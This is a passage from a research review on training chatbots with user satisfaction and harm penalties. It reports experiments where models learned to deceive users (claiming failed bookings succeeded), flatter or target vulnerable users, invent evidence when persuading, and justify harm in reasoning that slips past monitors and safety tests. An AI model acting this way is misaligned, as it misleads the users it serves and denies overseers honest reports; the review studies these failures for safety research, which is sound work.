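Cautions can also lower an answer's score. In one of Sharma and colleagues' test conversations, a tired user with a deadline, who hasn't eaten, asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Two answers both advise eating and then going back to work. One gives the advice as a series of orders, while the other adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. A preference model (or reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers scored the orders at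 0.838 and the gentler answer at −0.139. Across 360 such conversations, choosing the answer this model scored highest from as many as 32 did not much change the share of disempowering answers. The example also shows how debatable a harm label can be, since an exhausted person who asks for a decision may well be better off getting one.

Dislike of outright refusals explains very little of the criticism in Liu and colleagues' data. Refusals made up less than 3% of the responses in every group they sampled, and were about as common among responses that drew complaints as among those that drew praise. Refusals seldom earned hearts at Meta, but users can withhold a heart without complaining.

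### What more raters or better instructions would change

Adding raters to a majority vote helps when mistakes are accidental, such as a slip of the thumb or one person's odd taste, but makes things worse when most raters share the mistake. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of rejecting a harmful answer, a majority of 101 raters will reject it about 98% of the time. If the chance is 40%, perhaps because the answer is flattering, a majority will reject it only about 2% of the time.

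Extra raters can't reveal a hidden error, because Lang and colleagues' result holds even with unlimited comparisons. Telling raters to be suspicious when the assistant reports no errors would reduce the reward for hiding them, but it would also encourage needless reports. Raters need to see more of what the assistant did, and Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgements made with full information and many cheap ones made without it.

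Instructions cannot help raters detect regret that will only appear a week later. Detecting it requires feedback collected after the consequences are known. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which should help with messages that users come to regret but would do little about false beliefs that leave people satisfied.

Better instructions for raters are most likely to work against flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who were asked directly rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, by contrast, the vast majority of participants couldn't tell the two chatbots' styles apart. The studies also used different chatbots, so the direct question may not be the only reason their results differed, but raters using an ordinary thumbs button aren't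 asked about flattery. For better instructions to work, raters would also have to mark flattery down once they noticed it.

When an answer harms other people, or the user asked for the harmful content, someone other than the user should rate it. A person with no stake in a quarrel can take the absent person's side, as the Reddit readers did, and a trained rater with a list of harms can mark a jailbroken answer unsafe even if it pleased the user. These raters can also approve a true answer that the user dislikes, if they can check it. But they don't know the user, so they can't easily tell whether an affirming answer is comforting someone who is isolated or confirming a delusion.

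## What models learn when trained against predicted dissatisfaction

People's mistaken ratings do lasting damage only if models learn from them. Several groups have tested whether they do by training language models on feedback from simulated users, which are other language models told to react as a person would. These experiments reward predicted satisfaction instead of penalising predicted dissatisfaction, but both push a model in the same direction.

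### Four simulated services

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe, and placed it in four settings:

- Therapy: the user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking and wants encouragement to carry on.
- Booking: the user wants a ticket, table or room. The booking tool always fails, and the user sees neither the attempt nor the error.
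- Advice: the user wonders whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking, and may then do it.
- Politics: the user asks a question that gives away their political views.

In each round of training, the chatbot talked to simulated users in thousands of different situations, and a model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the chatbot with KTO, which learns directly from these labels, and used the new version in the next round. They stopped when the ratings stopped rising.

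Harmful answers became common within a few rounds, despite the chatbot's earlier safety training against them. In the therapy setting, it encouraged drug use and theft. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of risky actions, and in the politics setting, it agreed with users however extreme their views. In the booking setting, users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted an error, so it learned to avoid admitting one by claiming that the booking had succeeded, talking the user out of the trip, or continuing to ask for details as if it had never tried to book. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after this training.

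The booking result is the most convincing of the four because it depends only on users being unable to see the error, and nobody could. In the therapy setting, the researchers told the simulated users to want encouragement. In the advice setting, users who took the risky step had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly, a setup Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. These two settings show the effect of training on such feedback, but not how often real people would give it.

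Some of the behaviour carried over to settings where the chatbot had received no training. A chatbot trained only to give advice consistently lied about failed bookings, so it had learned something broader than encouraging risky actions. When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful answer as good for the user, even though the training had never involved written reasoning. A developer searching that reasoning for admissions of bad intent would have found few.

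### When only a few users are gameable

Many real people would dislike a therapist who encouraged their drinking. Williams and colleagues therefore divided users in the therapy setting into gameable users, who can be led by harmful means to give good feedback, and others who prefer sound advice. The chatbot received notes that described gameable users as trusting and easily led, and the others as independent.

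Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The rate of harm among gameable users was almost the same regardless of what share of users they made up.

A small share of gameable users offers little protection if the chatbot can tell them apart from other users. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement scores +1 with them and −1 with everyone else, while sound advice scores the reverse. A chatbot that must treat everyone alike averages −0.96 for encouragement and +0.96 for sound advice, so training favours sound advice. If it can tell the users apart, it can score +1 with all of them by encouraging only the gameable ones and giving the rest sound advice. Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of gameable users in the data matters more than their share, just as a model can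 learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. At a share of 2%, a service with a million rated conversations would have 20,000 from gameable users.

The chatbot can learn whom to target from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both groups, Williams and colleagues gave gameable users a fondness for red and the others a fondness for blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than with the original notes. The researchers suspect that descriptions such as "gullible" had made the safety-trained chatbot more careful. In another test, both groups began with identical messages and notes, so only their later replies could reveal who was gameable. The chatbot then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, whom it had presumably mistaken for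 gameable users.

### Adding a measure of harm

Because users' ratings can miss harm, Williams and colleagues first added existing safety data to every round of training, using people's comparisons of more and less harmful answers. This reduced harm slightly in some settings, but it wasn't very effective even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. This is probably because the safety data came from other conversations, so simulated users' ratings were still the only feedback on how to treat a gameable user in therapy.

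They next used GPT-4o-mini as a harm judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried asking the judge a plain question about harm, adding a list of principles to the question, and having it score harm on a five-point scale with a cut-off at 2. They also tried turning the removed conversations into thumbs-down examples. These filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and harm remained a problem for two reasons.

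In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the seriously harmful conversations. The chatbot learned from the milder ones that passed, where slightly more encouraging answers got better ratings. It then produced answers far worse than its training examples. Williams and colleagues report that by the end, the judge was removing almost every therapy conversation. A filter puts no penalty on anything below its cut-off, so which of the remaining answers training favours depends only on users' ratings.

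In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm. Filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, and the judge often didn't flag this. The researchers had shown the judge the failed booking and told it that hiding errors counts as deception, so a lack of information doesn't explain why it missed this.

Han and colleagues at Meta got a similarly disappointing result with real data. They tried to correct a bias against refusals in their model for predicting heart reactions by filtering its training examples with a safety classifier, but this made only a marginal difference.

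A penalty can also act on every answer during training, as in the formula R − λc. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested this on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models played prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and the reward was the change in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Like satisfaction, this reward depends only on the listener's reaction. When the juror's initial belief was 10%, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

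The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of 11 banned tactics that a judge model found in the prosecutor's arguments. The models used these tactics less than half as often, but became less persuasive than they would have been without the penalty. The smaller model's effect on the juror grew by 27%, compared with about 75% in a run with no penalty and a simpler prompt. Coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change their mind, fell more than distortions such as false evidence. The same judge model supplied the penalty and counted the tactics, so part of the fall may reflect tactics that the judge no longer recognised.

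Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognise invented evidence. The models became almost perfect at it, but the reward still favoured using falsehoods, and they used about as many banned tactics as before.

Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect the harm in the four simulated services. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic text on their trained chatbots, and most scores barely changed. When 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original, presumably because the tests contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. In the advice setting, sycophancy scores improved as the harm grew. Adding safety data to the training improved the therapy chatbot's test scores but did little to improve its behaviour with users.

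### Larger models and the harmful-exploitation gap

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) investigated which models are most prone to this behaviour. The researchers trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half of the users were gameable. The reward was a model's prediction of each user's satisfaction, from 1 to 10. A second model graded how far each answer encouraged harmful behaviour or, in the politics setting, took the user's side. These grades were not used in training.

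Their main measure is the harmful-exploitation gap:

gap = average harm score with gameable users − average harm score with other users

The measure is the largest gap that each model reached during training between its score with gameable users and its score with other users. A model that scores 6 with gameable users and 2 with the others has a gap of 4. A model that scores 6 with everyone has a gap of 0, so the measure detects targeting but not harm that affects all users equally.

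In the therapy setting, larger models tended to have smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap (−1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap). In the advice and politics settings, larger models tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. The politics result is the least reliable, because its correlation fell as low as 0.12 when one model was left out.

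Eshuijs and colleagues compared the therapy and advice settings to explain the reversal. In the therapy setting, the model was instructed that it was a therapy chatbot and had notes that explicitly identified some users as vulnerable. In the advice setting, it was simply a helpful chatbot and could recognise gameable users only by their tone, such as an eagerness for approval. The researchers made the advice setting more like therapy one step at a time. Giving the model the role of a therapist was enough to remove the link between greater size and greater harm. Adding notes about vulnerable users moved the correlation a little further, though not reliably. The correlation came close to the therapy result only after the researchers also removed the differences in tone.

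They interpret the results to mean that larger models are better at following both explicit signs that a situation calls for care and cues in a user's tone that flattery will work. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the settings and didn't measure what the models had detected.

The caution seems to come from safety training rather than size. Two models with about 7 billion parameters that hadn't been trained as chatbots developed large gaps in the therapy setting, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. The training method may also have helped preserve the caution. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five answers to the same message and strengthened those that scored above the others, so training could not strengthen a harmful answer that the model never wrote. Williams and colleagues selected the ten best of 160 conversations, so even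 a rare harmful answer could enter the training data.

A model's behaviour before training was a poor predictor of what it would learn. Three models from the Qwen family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all started the therapy setting with a gap of zero. The 4-billion model's gap stayed at zero for half of its training, then rose sharply and overtook those of the two smallest models in the family. Among existing safety benchmarks, the researchers found that only a sycophancy test helped predict the gap, and it was a strong predictor only in the advice setting.

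The reward in this experiment allows harmful answers but does not require them. A gameable user may want a reason to drink, but the satisfaction judge also gives credit for other qualities, such as asking the user questions, as a regression in a later section confirms. A model can therefore raise its score by being more attentive. In the therapy setting, the larger models earned high rewards while their harm scores stayed low. Pleasing users without harm was presumably harder in Williams and colleagues' booking setting, where the tool always failed and users disliked hearing about it. How much harm such a reward produces thus depends partly on whether a safe answer can also please the user.

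### A lower threshold for everyone

The models in these experiments nearly always had some clue to what each user wanted. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when that information is mostly hidden. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in RLVER, a published environment for making chatbots more empathetic, which bases the reward on a simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. In the standard version, 24.6% of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 50%.

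They then gave the model 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used. Readers had blamed the poster in half of them. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. That figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among training users, and stayed at 34–36% when there were none.

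This could happen because the model became worse at telling who was at fault, or because it became more willing to endorse people in general. Signal-detection theory, a standard method in psychology, distinguishes these explanations. It assumes that the model gives each post a score for how justified the poster seems, and endorses the poster if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the scores of at-fault posters form a bell curve around 0, and those of the other posters form one around 0.69, both with a standard deviation of 1. Discrimination is the distance between the two averages. With the threshold at 0.41, the model endorses 34% of at-fault posters and 61% of the others, the rates Zhang and colleagues measured before training.

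If the threshold is lowered by 0.46 and the curves stay the same, the model endorses 52% of at-fault posters and 77% of the others. The model could also have reached 52% by becoming worse at telling the two groups apart, but then its endorsement rate for the others would not necessarily have risen.

| | At-fault posters endorsed | Other posters endorsed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34% | 61% | 0.69 |
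| Lower threshold | 52% | 77% | 0.69 |
| Worse discrimination | 52% | 61% | 0.23 |

Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50% lowered the trained model's threshold for endorsing someone by 0.46 according to one judge model and by 0.69 according to another. The trained model endorsed people more readily, whether or not they were at fault. But its ability to tell the two groups apart didn't fall, and may even have risen slightly.

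Endorsement rose by 11 points even when at-fault posters asked the model to tell them if they were in the wrong, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask. The original model had barely responded to this request either.

Replacing the user's emotional state with a more neutral rating helped only a little. Zhang and colleagues had a separate model rate each whole conversation without seeing the user's goal, using criteria that didn't mention agreement. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the gap between training with 50% validation-seekers and training with none fell from 17 points to 13. The rater could see how pleased the users were, and its ratings probably reflected this. A neutral rater can therefore pass on the user's preferences if it can see the user's reactions.

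With direct penalties for endorsing people who hadn't sought validation, endorsement fell in some runs and rose in others, so the researchers don't recommend these penalties. They suggest controlling the threshold instead, for example by adding simulated users who reward the model for challenging them.

### When harm is targeted and when it spreads

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which they told the model each user's goal during training. The model then endorsed at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than before training. The reward and the mix of users hadn't changed, so knowing the user's goal turned a general shift into one that depended on what the user wanted. When the goal was hidden, users' opening messages predicted it only slightly better than chance.

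Whether the model can identify gameable users accounts for most of the difference between the three studies. A model that can identify them gains by treating them differently. Otherwise, it has to learn behaviour that works on average across all users, so the share who are gameable matters much more. If Zhang and colleagues' trend holds at low shares, 2% of validation-seekers would raise endorsement of at-fault posters by less than one percentage point, whereas in Williams and colleagues' experiment, 2% of gameable users was enough for the model to learn to target them.

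It's less clear what kind of cue a model needs. A favourite colour was enough for Williams and colleagues' chatbot to target users. Zhang and colleagues gave each type of user a meaningless tag and saw no targeting, but they ran this test only once, and training also went differently in other ways.

The two patterns need different measurements. A general rise in endorsement could leave the harmful-exploitation gap at zero, while an overall average can hide harm to gameable users. If those users make up 2% of the total, harming all of them raises the average by only two points. Standard sycophancy tests also failed to detect the general rise, as scores for the Qwen models stayed within about four points of the original.

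### From simulated users to real ones

All three studies used simulated users and models much smaller than those that leading companies now offer. Nobody knows whether the size effects that Eshuijs and colleagues found continue beyond 14 billion parameters. Their simulated satisfaction scores also depend heavily on which model does the simulating. When a second model rated the same answers, its satisfaction scores were within one point of the originals only 12% of the time, compared with 82% for harm scores.

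Some evidence suggests that simulated approval carries over to people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. Human participants then chose the trained model's sales pitches over the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. Across the three tasks, harmful content such as false product claims and disinformation increased after training in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The increases were often small in absolute terms. For example, one model's rate of misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. In both exceptions, the other model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.

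Meta's experiment with predicted hearts is closer to ordinary use, because Han and colleagues tested the trained chatbots on live users. The chatbots became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell somewhat despite a separate safety reward, but the researchers reported nothing like the encouragement of drug use in the simulated therapy setting. But they mostly compared averages over all users, which would hardly have changed if the chatbots had harmed only a small group.

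## A formal definition of harm and what it implies in changed environments

A harm-based penalty has to specify the baseline against which people are worse off. If a patient dies after taking a medicine, the medicine harmed them only if they would have lived without it, and a record of deaths doesn't show whether they would have. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) expressed this comparison as a formula that can serve as a penalty. They also proved that scores which omit the comparison can favour needlessly harmful actions when the environment changes, even if developers retrain the model in the new environment.

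### Comparing an outcome with what would have happened

The comparison requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how events cause one another. Each equation calculates one variable from its direct causes and a hidden factor, such as a patient's genes. Hidden factors differ between people, but each person's stay the same whichever action the agent takes. A researcher calculates a counterfactual, the outcome that would have followed another action, by inferring the hidden factors from what did happen, changing the action and recalculating the outcome.

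Richens and colleagues write x for the context, a for the action and y for the outcome. For a chatbot, a is the answer (which earlier formulas called y), and y is now what happens to the user afterwards. U(a, x, y) is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The baseline is a default action, ā, such as giving no treatment or following the usual guideline. Counterfactual harm is then

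h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here y* is an outcome the default action might have had for the same person, P(y* | a, x, y) is its probability given what actually happened, and the sum covers all such outcomes. The max means only losses count. If the person would have done worse under the default, the harm is zero and the difference counts as benefit.

On average, an action's benefit minus its harm equals its gain in utility over the default. An agent that maximises utility alone will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues replace utility with harm-penalised utility:

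U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y)

This objective has the usual form of task reward minus λ times a penalty, with harm as the penalty. An agent that maximises it accepts harm only when the benefit is at least 1 + λ times as large.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80% of patients recover, yet Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

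In their causal model, three independent hidden factors settle each patient's fate: whether the patient would recover untreated (50% would), whether they resist treatment 1 (40% do), and whether they are allergic to treatment 2 (20% are). Out of 100 patients, this gives:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Recover only because of treatment | 30 | 40 |
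| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Die only because of treatment | 0 | 10 |

If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. With λ = 1, the treatments' harm-penalised utilities are 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. A score based on recovery rates alone would rank them equally.

Penalising risk and penalising harm have different effects. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant with a penalty on variance never makes the trade at any weight. At low weights it enlarges the investment, and at higher weights it cancels, because the penalty treats ordinary market swings as if the assistant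 had caused them. An assistant with a harm penalty makes the trade if the penalty's weight, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so a harm penalty doesn't guarantee caution either.

### What the theorems prove

Richens and colleagues define a factual objective as a score that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if a policy can maximise it there while taking such actions.

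Their Theorem 2 shows that maximising harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful for any λ above zero, whatever the environment, the default action or the person's utility. This is because if another action offered at least as much utility and less harm, it would have a higher harm-penalised utility, so the chosen action could not have been the best.

Theorem 4 states that any factual objective becomes strictly harmful under some change in how actions lead to outcomes. This holds however long developers retrain the policy on the same objective in the new environment. The theorem requires a context in which outcomes matter for the default action and two others, meaning that the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the others. Theorem 3 is the same result for the person's own utility, and it requires only the default action and one other.

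The proof of Theorem 4 relies on pairs of environments that look identical in the data but differ in harm. Suppose treatments A and B each save 80% of patients, and half of all patients would recover untreated. Of the 20% who die after treatment B, half would have lived without it, so its harm is 10%. Now imagine two worlds:

- In the mild world, everyone who dies after treatment A would have died anyway, so its harm is 0%.
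- In the severe world, everyone who dies after treatment A would have lived without it, so its harm is 20%.

Recovery rates are the same in both worlds, so a treatment's average score under a factual objective is also the same in both. An objective that favours A is strictly harmful in the severe world, and one that favours B is strictly harmful in the mild world. Retraining doesn't help, because even unlimited data on treatments and recoveries would be the same in both worlds.

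The theorem as worded has an exception. An objective that rewards only the default action is never strictly harmful, because the default has zero harm when compared with itself. The proof excludes this case by restricting which actions the agent can choose. The exception is of little practical use, since the default in the example is to leave patients untreated, and half of them then die.

Theorem 3 also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. An agent that maximises a person's utility picks an action with the highest expected utility, so it can be strictly harmful only when a less harmful action has exactly the same expected utility, as with treatments 1 and 2.

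### Choosing a drug dose

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties can have a similar effect, because a utility maximiser will accept a lot of extra harm for a tiny gain. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that other researchers had fitted to trial data. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The default is no dose.

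The average effect is largest at 19.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose reduces expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. With λ at 100, the best dose is 17.3 mg.

However, the harm was very small to begin with. The paper's formula and parameters give an expected harm at 19.3 mg of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. Utility in this example depends only on symptoms, so the harm excludes side effects. The calculation also assumes that some of the chance variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same at any dose. A trial can't check this, because nobody can take two different doses at the same time.

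### What this means for learned penalties

Theorem 4 proves that a damaging change exists but doesn't show how likely one is. Its proof can use any probabilities for the outcomes and any hidden factors behind them, and it uses ones that make the actions equally good on average. A developer whose assistant moves from home repair to food supplements therefore can't use the theorem to estimate the risk.

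The theorem also gives no reason to prefer harm labels to rejection labels. A model that predicts thumbs-downs scores a prompt and an answer, as does the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on raters' safety labels, so both are factual objectives. A label that also took account of everything that later happened to the user would still be factual. Lang and colleagues' problem of hidden errors goes away if raters can see enough, but this problem remains because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

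Richens and colleagues give the example of a health assistant trained on feedback from its user and from clinicians, who penalise harmful actions by comparing them with standard treatment rules. This feedback can reflect what the clinicians know about the alternatives, but the reward model turns that knowledge into fixed scores for actions and outcomes, which may be wrong once the alternatives change.

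A developer could collect new labels after the change, and the theorem wouldn't apply because it assumes a fixed objective. But new labels help only if raters know what would have happened under the default action. Raters who saw only treatments and recoveries would have no reason to label the mild world differently from the severe one.

Harm-penalised utility avoids the problem because its causal model distinguishes the two worlds. Outcome data alone can't provide that model. Koch and Imai (2025) prove a general version of this limit in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. Even an ideal experiment can show which of two policies has the lower average loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each action's outcome, plus any part that the decision doesn't affect. A penalty for patients who die with treatment but would have lived without it doesn't meet this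 condition, because it depends on the two outcomes jointly.

When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper limit on harm instead. The share of patients a treatment harms can't exceed the share who die after it, or the share who would recover without it. For both treatments in their example, the smaller of these two shares is 20%. A penalty based on this limit never underestimates harm, but it is the same for a harmless drug as for one that causes 10% of all patients to die when they would otherwise have lived. Simulations are easier to work with, because a developer can rerun the same case with the default action.

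Tests of a trained model have a similar limit. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that observers can't infer from behaviour alone how harmful an AI system believes its own decisions to be.

### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. This is a level of well-being that serves as the standard for the situation. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

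- The outcome leaves the person below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default utility separates harming someone from failing to help them. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

Under this definition, an event can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack, so on a simple comparison, the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. Without the heart attack, he would then have lived, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict in cases like this by counting only some of the causal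 paths from an action to its outcome, but Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no principled way to choose the paths.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their definition to measure the amount of harm. They subtract the utility of the actual outcome from the default utility or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower. For the two treatments, they set the default utility at being cured. Treatment 2 then harms everyone it kills, which is 20% of patients. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die after it and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them. Richens and colleagues' figures were 10% for treatment 2 and 0% for treatment 1.

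Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and would therefore be preferable to one who gives treatment 2. This is a strong objection to minimising harm alone, but a weaker one to maximising harm-penalised utility. That utility is 0.5 for no treatment and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so treatment 2 is still better when λ is below 3.

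Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful. Treatment 1 never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment would, and doctors would normally call it less effective than treatment 2 for some patients, not harmful. They also describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so under the rival definition the officer harmed him.

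The two sides also disagree about whether the rival definition is practical to compute. Deciding whether an action caused an outcome in this broader sense can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most real cases to involve few variables with few values, but Richens and colleagues point out that even their simple dose model has infinitely many possible doses and outcomes.

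Under both definitions, whether an action counts as harmful depends on the chosen default, and both groups regard this flexibility as a strength. The flexibility is less attractive in a training penalty, because a developer could make a model look harmless by setting a low default. Richens and colleagues say that their impossibility result doesn't extend to the rival definition, so anyone who prefers that definition needs a separate argument against factual objectives.

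### The debate in medicine

Some statisticians doubt that decisions should depend on counterfactual harm at all. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) contrast it with what they call interventionist harm, where a treatment harms a patient if people with the same relevant known features do worse on average with it than without it. A randomised trial can measure this. Neither treatment in the example is harmful by this standard, because both raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%.

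Sarvet and Stensrud argue that avoiding counterfactual harm generally means accepting more deaths. If treatment 2 were the only one available, an agent with λ above 3 would withhold it, and 30 more patients in every 100 would die. Some people may accept the extra deaths because they think killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, but that is a moral judgement that nobody can settle with data.

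Mueller and Pearl objected that rational decision-makers shouldn't ignore counterfactual analysis. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answered in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. In an expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues describe this debate as a simpler form of their own debate with Richens and colleagues, because Mueller and Pearl in effect treat "no treatment" as the default action.

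### Choosing a default for an AI assistant

Some AI systems have an obvious default. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied systems that help people classify things by narrowing the list of possible answers. The default there is to let people decide alone. The system causes harm when a person who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong because of the shorter list. Their method keeps the frequency of such harm below a limit the user sets. In tests with predictions from two studies of human participants, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

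The default is less obvious for a chatbot. Suppose a user is already planning to take a dangerous supplement, and the chatbot encourages them. If the default is silence, the encouragement does no harm, because the user would have taken the supplement anyway. If the default is an accurate warning that would have changed the user's mind, the encouragement is harmful. Similarly, a refusal can't be harmful if refusing is the default, but it can be if the default is competent advice.

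The developer also needs a measure of utility that doesn't depend on approval. If U were the user's satisfaction rating, h would measure lost satisfaction. In Williams and colleagues' booking setting, a user who never learned that the booking had failed would then count as unharmed, so the harm penalty would miss the failure, just as a penalty on predicted rejection would.

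## Penalties from models trained to judge harm

Developers rarely have the causal model needed to measure counterfactual harm, so in practice they penalise harm by having another model, a harm judge, rate how harmful each answer is. The rating doesn't depend on whether the user liked the answer, but it is still a proxy because the judge rates the text without observing its consequences. Its standard of harm also comes from the people who wrote its instructions or labelled its training examples.

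### Labels, rules and severity scales

The simplest judges are trained on answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the safety reward model for its R1 model this way, using 106,000 prompts and written guidelines. These labels don't show how harmful an unsafe answer is, so an insult and instructions for making a poison get the same label.

OpenAI has scored answers against more detailed rules since it launched GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, found that language models judge one simple statement at a time more accurately than they apply a whole policy. They therefore broke a policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "complies with the request". A grader model estimates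 the probability φ that each statement is true of an answer, and the total reward is

R_total = R + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

where R is an ordinary helpfulness reward and each weight wᵢ sets how much a statement counts. To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt. If the prompt called for a refusal, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. Fitting adjusts the weights until each better answer beats each worse one by at least a point. If the ideal refusal scores 2.4 and a judgemental one 2.0, the shortfall is 0.6.

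Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on safety ratings from experienced annotators. Members of the team then rated the resulting models' answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers free of forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

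The rules gave a better balance, but not the safest model. They also needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. But the method needs a capable grader. The largest grader matched the researchers' labels 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

Many of the rules concern manners. A refusal without an apology gets a lower reward than one with an apology, even though it does no more harm. This part of the reward therefore doesn't measure harm, though users may well prefer the apology.

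A severity scale can keep closer to harm. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, had a judge model rate the harm that an answer itself would enable:

1. little or no harm
2. minor wrongdoing that can be undone
3. a grave crime without violence, or harm to specific people
4. violence, or harm on a large scale
5. catastrophe

A refusal, a warning, or a harmless answer that misses the point scores 1, no matter how dangerous the request was. The researchers used this scale only to evaluate models, but a developer could turn it into a penalty with c = (score − 1)/4.

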